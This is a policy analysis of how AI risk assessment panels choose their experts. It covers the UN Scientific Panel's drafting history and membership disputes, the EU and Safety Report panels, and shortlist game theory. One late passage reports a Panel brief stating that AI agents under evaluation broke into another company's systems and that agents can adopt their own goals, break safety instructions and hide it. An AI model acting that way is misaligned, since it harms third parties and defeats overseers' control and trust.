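# Selection committees and the political independence of AI risk assessment bodies

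## What a selection committee is supposed to do

A selection committee chooses, screens or shortlists the members of an expert panel, court or board. Many American states use one, called a nominating commission, to pick judges. The draft founding text for the United Nations' panel on artificial intelligence also provided for one until June 2025. The committee is meant to stop politicians from filling the seats with their friends, but politicians commonly have a say in who sits on the committee, so it is unclear whether it makes the panel any less political.

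The experts at issue sit on assessment bodies, which are panels that report on the state of the evidence about AI's risks and effects. One example is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes as forty experts with a mandate to synthesise existing research into annual reports. Assessment bodies have no power to make rules, so their influence depends on what their members conclude. Members have unusual room to reach different conclusions about AI because the catastrophes that risk models try to anticipate have not happened. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that modellers therefore cannot test their estimates against a record, as actuaries test a flood model against past floods, and rely on expert judgement instead.

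That kind of judgement mixes fact with policy. Moy (2005), in *Political and Professional Considerations in the Appointment of Advisory Committee Members*, takes an example from the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro about how much statistical confidence an expert should demand before naming a cause. Scientists want high confidence before they publish, while an official with hundreds of lives at stake might reasonably act on less. Neither threshold is a scientific finding, so two equally competent panels could read the same studies and report differently. A government therefore has reason to care who sits on the panel even if it would never appoint anyone incompetent.

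### Capture, and the committee as a remedy

Political capture occurs when governments or parties control a body's membership or findings for their own ends and against the body's mandate. For example, an energy minister might pack a climate panel with friends of the government to get softer findings. Real cases are more open to dispute. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, made his own appointments to the panel that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, and the American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued over changes to the panel and to the immunization schedules. They won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that appeals judges were puzzled by the order suspending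 Kennedy's appointments, and that one could not tell what authority it rested on. The suit is about administrative procedure, so a court can settle it without deciding whether Kennedy turned the panel against its mandate, which is harder to prove.

Industry capture is the same kind of control, exercised by the firms whose products the body assesses. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that critics diagnose it far too readily. They ask for three things before anyone uses the word: a refutable account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry strong enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. Their closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until it was abolished, and even there they find reason to question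 the evidence. They are stricter about a famous 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come round to the railroads' view. The letter shows only what Olney, an interested party, expected the commission to do.

Both of those bodies were regulators that could grant real favours, but the same caution applies to an expert panel. Oweke counts four of the UN Panel's forty members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. By Carpenter and Moss's test, that is a reason to watch the panel's findings, but it falls well short of proof that anyone has captured the panel.

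The American nominating commission is a simple example of a selection committee. In 22 states, the governor appoints supreme court justices after a commission has recommended candidates (Gordon, 2024). Worldwide, about 10 per cent of jurisdictions had a judicial council or appointment commission in 1985, and by 2015 such bodies took part in selecting judges in almost 60 per cent of countries, according to figures cited by Kosař and Šipulová in *Politics of judicial governance*.

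### The appointment chain

Appointing an expert to a panel takes a series of decisions, and a government that wants friendly experts may need to control only one or two of those decisions.

Selection begins with a call for candidates. Someone writes the panel's mandate, lists the qualifications and decides how widely to advertise. Politicians take this stage seriously. *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions* (Forum and Hesstvedt, 2025) recounts how Norway's Green Party nearly brought down the government in 2025 over whether a commission on the country's economy would have to evaluate oil investments and climate change. A government can also choose not to publicize the call. Congress has sometimes ordered American agencies to ask the public for nominees, but Moy notes that it seldom gives such guidance.

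The next step is nomination, where the most important rule is who may propose candidates. A government that controls all nominations can exclude its critics from the start, so it has no need to interfere later. Under many environmental treaties, governments send their own officials to the expert bodies. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, observe that these experts are not necessarily expected to depart from their government's political line. They suggest that governments instead invite proposals from leading research institutions and appoint from the resulting list.

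At the screening stage, someone checks the candidates for expertise, conflicts of interest and balance. Vague criteria give the screener wide discretion. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees to have "fairly balanced" membership without defining balance, and Moy found nothing in the act or its regulations that forbids an agency from considering a candidate's party. Precise criteria also have loopholes. Some American agencies must reserve seats for members of both parties, and *Partisan Balance with Bite* reports the suspicion that presidents satisfy this rule by choosing members of the other party who are really allies.

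The remaining candidates go on a shortlist, which is sent to the appointing authority, the president, governor, UN General Assembly or other body whose formal act puts someone in office. The authority must choose from the shortlist if it is binding but not if it is advisory. Length also matters, because a list of one leaves no choice, while a list of six may well include someone the authority likes. Governments can also influence the list before it is final. Forum and Hesstvedt describe ministers who get candidates' rankings changed or suggest names early on, in countries with strict merit rules for the civil service.

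The authority then appoints the candidates, refuses them or delays the decision. If it must vote on a slate, a complete list of members accepted or rejected in a single vote, it cannot reject individuals, but it can threaten to reject the whole slate to get one person removed.

Renewal and removal come last, and the government keeps control of both if the committee only selects new members. Members of American advisory committees can ordinarily be removed at will by whoever appointed them, who also sets the length of their terms. Governments can use reappointment to put pressure even on judges. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes. *Can Judicial Norms Protect Against Political Pressure?* (2021) describes how the United States began to put its own nationals' reappointments to that body in doubt when they did not dissent as often or as forcefully as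 it might have wished.

### Three claims and three doubts

Advocates say that a selection committee filters out unqualified candidates. The American Bar Association has recommended since the 1930s that governors appoint judges from a commission's list, reasoning that people who know the profession can tell a good candidate from a bad one. This screening does little to stop a government from picking the most loyal of several well-qualified candidates.

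They also say that it makes interference harder and more visible, because a government that wants its own candidate must now reject or pressure a committee. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) adds in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* that legal independence signals how much interference is legitimate, and that politicians who value an agency's credibility may hold back to avoid damaging it. Much of this depends on publicity, because a minister can ignore a secret shortlist without embarrassment.

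The remaining claim is that a committee divides power over appointments. Ennser-Jedenastik reasons that loyalists may find it harder to get in when parliament or the agency itself has a share in appointments, rather than a single minister controlling them. A minister who appoints the whole committee still holds that power, even if the members share the work.

A government can capture the selection committee itself. Gordon asks whether a commission in a state with bitterly polarised judicial politics would reproduce the same quarrel among its members. If the parties choose the members, this can happen without anyone instructing them.

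A committee that is independent of the political parties is still influenced by its members' own leanings, a problem called selector skew in this report. Critics of American nominating commissions say that state bar associations often dominate them and that lawyers' views may differ from the electorate's. Moy cites a similar argument about scientists, that people in the same subspecialty develop similar biases. A selection committee of computer scientists might therefore undervalue economists or labour lawyers, even when acting in good faith.

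The last doubt is whether governments will listen. They tend to heed findings they had some part in producing, and Oweke warns that complete isolation from governments can make a panel's work irrelevant to them. During the UN negotiations, developing countries wanted more say over nominations for roughly this reason, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. *Can Judicial Norms Protect Against Political Pressure?* similarly argues that if states have too little control over a tribunal, they take back its powers or never create it. The worry is real but easy to overstate. Two of the main reasons Gottstein and Matz give for politicians ignoring experts are that the advice would lose them votes and that the opposition has already taken it up, and both would apply whoever had chosen the experts.

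### How researchers measure politicization

Political scientists usually define politicization as using political criteria instead of merit to appoint, keep, promote or dismiss officials. A politically motivated appointment is one made for loyalty to the government rather than fitness for the mandate. Because it depends on a motive, it is hard to observe directly, so researchers count things they expect to accompany it.

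The most common measure is party ties. Ennser-Jedenastik checked about 700 top appointments to regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries for people who had held public or party office, stood for election, worked as a political aide, joined a party or been described in the press as close to one. Forum and Hesstvedt matched more than 15,000 members of Norwegian government commissions against the names of all local and national election candidates from 1972 to 2023, and found a party affiliation for 25 per cent of them. Earlier work had looked only at members' current positions and concluded that politicians played a small part. Party ties don't prove that someone is incompetent or will obey the party, and Ennser-Jedenastik assumes neither. The measure would also miss a good deal of political dependence on an international scientific panel, since an expert can depend on a government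 for a salary or a grant without belonging to any party.

Other researchers look at what appointees do. The WTO's Appellate Body assigned three of its seven members to each appeal at random, which allows a fair comparison between cases with and without a judge from the defendant's country. *Can Judicial Norms Protect Against Political Pressure?* found no consistent national bias in 25 years of rulings, except that the share of findings in the complainant's favour fell by 29 per cent when the chair of the three came from the defendant's country. But the odds of a dissenting opinion rose more than fivefold when one of the three came from that country. The paper's explanation is that a united group protects its members from political pressure, which has more effect when one person becomes visible. Assessment bodies that publish a single agreed report protect their members in the same way, but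 because individual positions stay hidden, researchers have little to count.

Another measure is whether appointees keep their jobs after a change of government. Legal independence, which is written in statute, is distinct from actual independence, which shows in conduct. Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used data on the appointment of agency chiefs as a stand-in for actual independence. They found that legal independence contributes to it, along with the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a decision. In a study of 300 agency chiefs, Ennser-Jedenastik found that strong legal independence protected those with ties to the opposition from early removal.

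Yet in Ennser-Jedenastik's 2016 study, 35 per cent of appointees in the most independent fifth of agencies had ties to a governing party, compared with 14 per cent in the least independent fifth. Both results can be true, because a government that cannot give officials orders or easily dismiss them has more reason to appoint a friend. Whether a researcher calls the independent agencies well protected or the most political can therefore depend on whether they count only dismissals or only party ties.

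### Why simple comparisons mislead

If judges in places with a selection committee are less partisan than judges elsewhere, the committee may be the cause, or those places may already have had calmer politics and adopted a committee because of that. Gordon explains that American research has this problem because states rarely change how they select judges, so nearly all comparisons are between states. Alabama elects its judges in partisan contests and Massachusetts has its governor appoint them, but the two states differ in many other ways that might explain a difference in rulings.

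The error can also run in the other direction. Governments known for cronyism have the most to gain from a show of independence, and if they adopt committees for that reason, the committees will look useless or harmful. Ennser-Jedenastik raises this possibility about the rise from 14 to 35 per cent, since countries with heavily politicized public sectors may have written stronger independence into law because they needed the credibility. The pattern also appears among agencies within the same country, which weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

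Better designs make comparisons within a single country or state. Forum and Hesstvedt follow the same Norwegian parties in and out of office, and find that a party's members become more likely to get seats on commissions once it enters government. In Kansas, roughly half the judicial districts elect trial judges in partisan contests, while the rest use nominating commissions. But the districts with commissions also hold retention elections, in which voters decide only whether a sitting judge should stay. A difference between the two groups of districts could therefore come from how judges got the job or from what they must do to keep it.

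No study has tested a selection committee on an AI panel, so all the evidence is by analogy from courts, regulators, central banks and other expert bodies. The analogy is weakest on power, because judges and regulators make binding decisions, while an assessment body only reports. A government therefore has less to gain from capturing an assessment body than from capturing a court, and can more easily ignore its reports.

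## How AI assessment bodies choose their experts

Governments negotiated for seven months over the UN Panel, although it can only issue reports. They had agreed in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, to create the panel, and left the General Assembly to work out its rules. Two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, led the talks as co-facilitators and issued the drafts. The clause on choosing members changed in every draft. For twenty days, from mid-May to early June 2025, it gave a selection committee the power to appoint all forty experts.

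### The appointment clause, draft by draft

The idea of a committee came out of the first consultations. The co-facilitators summarised these in February in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which proposed an open nomination process "overseen by a selection committee". The co-facilitators did not specify who would sit on the committee, or whether it would pick the experts or only supervise the process.

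The selection committee was missing from the zero draft, the first full draft, of 19 March. CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks, describes the draft's two-tier panel in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of twenty, and governments, voting in the General Assembly, would elect an Advisory Committee of forty. The Secretary-General's appointees would control the work, since they would define the research areas, appoint the chairs of the working groups and oversee everything the Panel produced, while the elected advisers would contribute to it.

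Delegations went through that draft five times in six weeks, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The first revision, of 15 May, proposed a single panel of forty members and an Independent Appointment Committee of twenty to choose them. Under this plan, described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, member states would nominate candidates for ten of the committee's seats, and the Plenary on AI, a new subsidiary of the General Assembly, would elect them. The Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. The committee would then appoint the Panel's members for three-year terms.

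This committee would have had more power than the American nominating commissions that recommend judges to a governor, because it would have appointed the experts itself rather than sending the Assembly a shortlist to accept or refuse. If it decided by simple majority, neither the states' ten members nor the Secretary-General's ten could have outvoted the other ten. Governments would still have been close to the process. They choose the Secretary-General, and the Plenary that elected half of the committee would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input.

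Delegations discussed the first revision on three days in late May. On 4 June the co-facilitators replaced it with a second revision that had no committee and no Plenary. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of forty people for the General Assembly to appoint. The final text kept this basic arrangement.

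Each of the remaining changes involved only a few words. The United Nations' second revision, third revision and fourth revision (2025) all have the title *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. The last row below gives the version that governments adopted, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325.

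| Version | Secretary-General's list | Nominations that deserve "due consideration" | Limit on members | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June 2025 | "closed list" of 40 | from member states and others | none | encouraged |
| Third revision, 24 June 2025 | list of 40 | from member states and others | two per nationality | required |
| Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 | list of 40 | none mentioned | two per affiliation | required |
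| Resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025 | list of 40 | from member states | two per nationality or affiliation | required |

A closed list presumably meant that the Assembly could not add or swap names. The third revision omitted the word "closed", and the adopted clause leaves unclear whether the Assembly may reject one person on the list and appoint the rest.

The wording on nominations changed in governments' favour. Until July, all nominees were entitled to "due consideration", whether a government or someone else had put them forward. The fourth revision removed the phrase, which returned in August but applied only to member states' nominees, although anyone could still apply.

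A cap on nationality keeps one country from filling the Panel, and a cap on affiliation does the same for a company or university. The co-facilitators replaced the nationality cap with the affiliation cap in July, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes. The Assembly eventually adopted both.

The June draft encouraged candidates to declare all "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The adopted text makes disclosure compulsory but drops those adjectives, which narrows the duty somewhat. It still covers financial, professional and personal interests that may affect a member's impartiality. Candidates must declare these interests when they are nominated and keep the declaration up to date if appointed. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations.

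Under the adopted clause, the Secretary-General publishes criteria, holds an open call and recommends forty people, and the Assembly appoints them "in a time-bound manner". UN employees cannot serve. The grounds for selection are outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance between regions and between men and women. The Secretary-General must also take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The resolution does not assign weights to these considerations, so whoever screens the candidates has a great deal of discretion.

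The resolution has no rules on reappointing or removing members. Governments can still put pressure on the Panel as a whole, because the Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at a review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. Governments could therefore rewrite or end the Panel's mandate before the first members' terms finish in February 2029.

### What each side wanted

The main dispute was over government influence. Developing countries, which negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77 and China, wanted it, while richer countries opposed it. The developing countries asked for a bigger part in nominations and for governments to guide the Panel on administrative and governance matters, according to Oweke, who represented them in UN negotiations on AI.

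In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published two weeks after the second revision, the digital rights group Global Partners Digital called the appointment committee an important improvement and its removal part of "a clear regression". The group thought the new process too centred on states and asked for outsiders to have a broader role in choosing the experts. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the second revision. Their stated complaint was broader than appointments, because they wanted institutions that would give priority to helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

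The change was only partly "state-centric". The first revision would have let governments nominate and elect half of the selectors, but not vote on the experts. The second took away their role in choosing selectors but gave them a vote on the finished list of experts. The Secretary-General gained most, going from choosing ten of the twenty selectors to choosing all forty names on the list. According to CADE's summary, the committee had no seats reserved for civil society, so civil society's influence would have depended on the Secretary-General's ten choices or on a friendly government.

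Researchers at Oxford had already suggested openly giving governments the power to approve the experts. In April, their response to the zero draft, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), proposed an advisory council of forty member states. The General Assembly would elect the council for three years, perhaps with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to all. By custom, the council would include the leading AI countries. The UN's digital office would screen applicants against published criteria and recommend a slate of fifteen to twenty experts for the council to approve.

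Their entry rules were much stricter than the UN's. Nobody who worked for a government or a company could join the expert committee, nor could anyone who earned significant consulting fees from either, but former employees could. People with industry ties could sit only on the working groups under the committee, with at most three in each group.

Morse and colleagues argue that some indirect political influence makes governments more likely to find a panel's work relevant. They point to civil aviation, where a council of 36 governments appoints the expert commission, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a board of 35 governments approves updates to safety standards. These precedents are encouraging evidence that governments would cooperate with a panel chosen this way, but weaker evidence that the panel would tell them things they do not want to hear.

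The plan also gave the council power over the experts' findings. The council would approve the annual report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus, and could amend the wording by the same majority. Any government could add a footnote of dissent. This makes interference harder than under a consensus rule, which lets one government hold up a sentence. But a government that had failed to keep an expert off the panel would get another chance to interfere when the council voted on that expert's conclusions, and on a strict reading fourteen of the forty governments could block the whole report.

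It is unclear why the appointment committee was dropped. In the letter accompanying the second revision, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that they had worked from member states' edits and from "bridging proposals" on points of disagreement, but they did not mention the committee. Oweke does not mention it either. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* identifies a different issue as contentious, a plan for the Assembly to negotiate a separate resolution on AI governance.

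The committee may have been dropped because it depended on the Plenary on AI, which was dropped at the same time, though the General Assembly could have elected the states' ten members instead. The committee may also have suited neither side. Richer countries may have disliked giving governments ten selectors, and developing countries may have disliked giving up the final vote on the experts. Both explanations are guesses, so the episode is poor evidence that governments considered an independent committee and found it unworkable.

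### From 2,600 applications to a single vote

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. It asked for a form and a short CV, both in English, and offered no pay. The lack of pay probably favoured professors and corporate researchers over the staff of small charities, because unpaid work is easiest for people whose employers let them do it on salary. Even so, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, or about 65 for each seat.

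The candidates had to be reduced to forty. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres credits "independent review" by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. These three UN bodies did much of the work that a selection committee would otherwise have done.

Governments had been wary of these three UN bodies. Oweke describes agencies competing over AI as donor money shrinks, lobbying governments for stronger mandates, and interpreting the rules in their own favour. Governments wanted UN staff to handle only logistics and were unwilling to let the digital office run the Panel's secretariat. In June 2025 the co-facilitators removed the three bodies' names from the clause on staff support. All three still reviewed the candidates and now help staff the secretariat, which the digital office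 coordinates.

There is no sign that the reviewers favoured anyone, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. The UN lists the resolution's criteria in its FAQ but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them or who the reviewers were. A committee with named members would at least have given critics someone to question. Under the UN's rules, only the Secretary-General is answerable for the list, and he is very unlikely to have read all 2,600 applications.

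The Panel's membership met the formal requirements. It has 19 women and 21 men, of 37 nationalities according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Three countries (China, Germany and the United States) and two universities (Princeton and ETH Zurich) reached the limit of two members each.

Nationality is a poor guide to where the members work. Eight hold posts at American universities, but only two of those count as American. The other six count towards Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. The cap on nationality applies in the same way whether a developing country is pleased to have a well-connected scientist abroad under its name or would have preferred someone who knows conditions at home.

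On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all forty experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. About seventy of the UN's 193 members took no part. The Assembly held a vote only because the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", called it an overreach of the UN's mandate and accused the organisation of trying to "regulate or stifle" important technologies. The speech did not single out any expert. A selection committee would have done little to answer the American complaint, which was about sovereignty and the UN's competence.

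Paraguay also voted against and Tunisia abstained, with no recorded explanation from either. Ukraine abstained too. Its representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, citing close links to Russian institutions and a management post at a leading state-owned bank. The only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

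The forty names were put to the vote as a single slate, so Ukraine could not oppose just one expert. Voting on a slate protects members from governments that want to remove them for political reasons, but it equally protects a member whose conflict of interest should be examined more closely. Conflicts therefore need to be identified earlier, while the reviewers can still choose someone else.

Most other speakers were supportive. Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Cyprus, for the European Union and several other countries, asked members to uphold the Panel's independence. Britain's representative urged the Panel's forty members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures. The resolution had left these procedures open because, according to Oweke, governments could not agree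 on detailed operating rules.

### Disputes over independence

Much of the criticism since then has been about companies. Oweke counts four members as employees of big American technology firms: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Under the UN's nationality rule they count towards Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so the cap on Americans does not apply to them. The cap on affiliations limits each firm to two seats but does not limit the industry's total. The Oxford proposal would have barred all four from its expert committee. Oweke doubts that the Panel can be shielded from undue influence by big tech, noting that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

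Ties to governments have had less attention, although they are closer to the original worry about political capture. Besides Neznamov, the members include Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Many good scientists accept the honour of such a post, and doing so does not show that they take instructions from the government, but it does give them something to lose if they embarrass it.

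Funding is another possible source of influence. Under the resolution, the UN supports the Panel from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions from governments, companies, foundations and other donors, which it must make public. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund created with technology wealth. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the report for giving no amounts or conditions and for not separating cash from help in kind. The preliminary report also contained no declarations of members' interests.

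Tucker and colleagues add that none of this is evidence of capture. The Panel may well have complied with the resolution, which does not require it to publish declarations and is vague about how much detail on donations the public should get. Tucker and colleagues want more than the resolution requires. They point to the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable database of its experts' interests, and want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts with rules for recusal. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular report.

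The article discloses at its foot that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and that the site that published it has received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither fact weakens the argument. If anything, they show how few people and funders there are in this field, and how easily readers can weigh such ties once they are disclosed.

Tucker and colleagues also thought the report gave too much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk and too little to harms from systems already in use, and they observed that these priorities match the research of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The members' interests could have set the agenda, but it is equally possible that experts on catastrophic risk joined the Panel because they had good reason to think the subject important. Tucker and colleagues did not claim to know which, and asked the Panel to explain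 how it ranked its topics. They also objected that the consensus text recorded disagreement only by noting that "no member endorses every point", which makes it hard to tell whether a member with a conflict of interest had argued for softer wording.

The Oxford proposal left open whether governments could filter the Panel's reports. According to the UN's FAQ, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The Panel's co-chairs must hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution gives governments no power to change the text. On paper, this gives the Panel more independence than the proposal offered.

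In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief critical of OpenAI, a leading AI company. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release for the brief, the Panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It also raised a more serious concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

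The brief's criticism of OpenAI is very weak evidence that the Panel is independent, although a captured panel might have been gentler. No member lists OpenAI as an employer. Among the members' employers, Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, while Microsoft has invested heavily in it, so their interests differed. The findings also matched what some members already thought. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, has warned about loss of control over AI for years. Most importantly, the brief criticised a company, so it doesn't show whether the Panel would be as blunt about a government.

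Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) described close links between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the investigation. This charge differs from the one about employees, since a member can have a link to a company's funder without receiving anything from the company. The acknowledgement strengthens the case for publishing declarations of interest. To show industry capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, critics would still need to find a conclusion that moved in the companies' favour and trace it to the donors, and the brief on OpenAI seems to be weak evidence of this.

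Reviewers apparently assessed declarations of interests before nomination and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. Kahl (2026) reports this in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a commentary from November, and presents it as good practice. If the account is right, someone examined Neznamov's bank post and the four company jobs before the list reached the Assembly. But the check was private and evidently did not reassure Ukraine. Unless the UN publishes the declarations or the safeguards, readers of a report cannot tell which members should have stayed out of which discussion.

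### The Safety Report and the EU panel

Two other prominent assessment bodies also have no selection committee. The first produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the British government commissioned and Bengio has chaired. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, whose members give technical feedback on drafts. The chair leads the writing and, as Kahl notes, has had authority over the report's scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. In 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The government wanted researchers and writers who answered to the chair, and Mila could employ them.

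This method keeps governments' nominees from writing the report. A country can send a loyal official to the advisory panel, but that official can only comment. However, the British government picked the chair, and the chair picks the writers, so a government that wanted a favorable report would need to make only one politically motivated appointment. Selector skew is a risk even with an excellent chair, because one person's sense of which questions matter can shape the choice of the whole writing team. The UN Panel spreads its seats across 37 nationalities partly to avoid this.

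The European Union's scientific panel affects companies more directly. Its members advise the EU's AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They alert the office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, according to the European Commission. They make no rules, but their advice can affect which obligations a company faces, so firms have a stronger motive to influence the panel than to influence an annual UN summary.

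The European Commission chooses the members of its AI Scientific Panel itself from an open call. Its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) advertised sixty places in June 2025, with renewable 24-month terms. The Commission announced the appointments almost a year later, on 1 June 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026), and has now recruited all sixty experts. The UN took less than five months from opening its call to the vote in the General Assembly, so a political vote need not make appointments slow.

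Article 68 of the AI Act requires the experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, a condition that the UN Panel's four company employees would struggle to meet. It also requires the Commission to ensure fair geographical representation. The protection against political influence is weaker. The experts advise the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission also selects them and decides whether to renew their terms after two years. An expert who hoped to stay on would have some reason to avoid displeasing it. No single institution that uses the UN experts' reports has this control over them.

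The three selection methods differ, but some experts have been chosen through more than one. Bengio chaired the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Kahl makes no allegation against him, but asks whether any institution considers how such roles affect one another. Selectors may have separately judged a distinguished scientist to be suitable, or later selectors may have relied on earlier choices, and outsiders cannot tell which. Governments should therefore be careful about treating the same warning in reports from more than one of these bodies as independent confirmation.

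## How a shortlist changes who gets appointed

Most selection committees only send the government a shortlist, unlike the committee in the UN's May 2025 draft. How much a binding shortlist limits the government depends on how many names are on it and how many people applied.

The economists Salvador Barberà and Danilo Coelho call this arrangement the rule of k names. A committee votes on a list of k candidates, and someone outside the committee appoints one of them. Their 2004 paper, *On the rule of k names*, traces it to the early sixth century, when clergy and leading citizens in parts of Eastern Europe proposed three candidates and the archbishop made one of them bishop. As of 2004, Brazil's president chose the heads of federal universities from lists of three, and Chile's president chose supreme court judges from lists of five that the court drew up. American nominating commissions also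 follow this pattern.

### Why three names amount to two vetoes

The committee decides alone if k, the number of names on the shortlist, is one, and the government decides alone if the list has to include every candidate. For lengths in between, Barberà and Coelho work out what happens when both sides know each other's preferences and plan accordingly. In the simplest case, where the committee's members all agree and there are c candidates, the appointee is the committee's favourite among the government's top c − k + 1.

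When a committee shortlists k of c candidates, the government appoints the one it likes best from the list. The list must include at least one of the government's top c − k + 1 candidates, because only k − 1 candidates rank below them. The committee can choose which of these top candidates is appointed by listing that person with k − 1 people the government likes less. The result is the same as if the government could veto k − 1 candidates and the committee then chose freely from the rest. A list of three therefore gives the government two vetoes, which is much less power than the list seems to offer.

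Barberà and Coelho (2013), in *Balancing the Power to Appoint Officers*, calculate how well the committee and the government each do on average if their preferences are random and unrelated. With eleven candidates and a list of three, their formulas give the appointee an average rank of 1.2 in the committee's order of preference, where 1 is its favourite, and 5 in the government's. Choosing a candidate at random would give each side an average of 6, so the government does only slightly better than chance. The list would need eight names to make the two sides about equal.

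In practice, lists are usually much shorter than that, but committees may also know less about what the government wants. If the committee knows nothing about this and lists its own favourites, four names out of eleven are enough for equality. Barberà and Coelho treat the two cases as upper and lower bounds.

### Eleven candidates on a line

Suppose eleven experts apply for one seat on an assessment body. There is one at each whole number on a scale from 0 (most worried about AI's risks) to 10 (least worried). The committee prefers the candidate at 4, and the government prefers the one at 9. Each wants the appointee to be as close as possible to its preferred candidate on the scale.

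An honest committee lists the candidates nearest to 4. If the shortlist has three names, the committee lists 3, 4 and 5, and the government appoints 5. If it has five names, the committee lists 2 to 6, and the government appoints 6.

A strategic committee can get its favourite appointed by padding the list with people further from the government. If it submits 2, 3 and 4, the government appoints 4 because it likes 4 best of the three.

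| Names on the list | Honest list | Appointee | Strategic list | Appointee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 to 7 | 7 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 to 9 | 9 | 0 to 9 | 9 |

The strategic committee can get the candidate at 4 appointed with any list of up to five names, because it can fill the other places with the candidates at 0, 1, 2 and 3, whom the government likes less. With six names it has no more such candidates to add and must accept 5, and with seven it must accept 6. With ten names the government gets 9. The committee could leave 9 off that list, but the government would then be indifferent between 8 and 10, so the committee would gain nothing on average.

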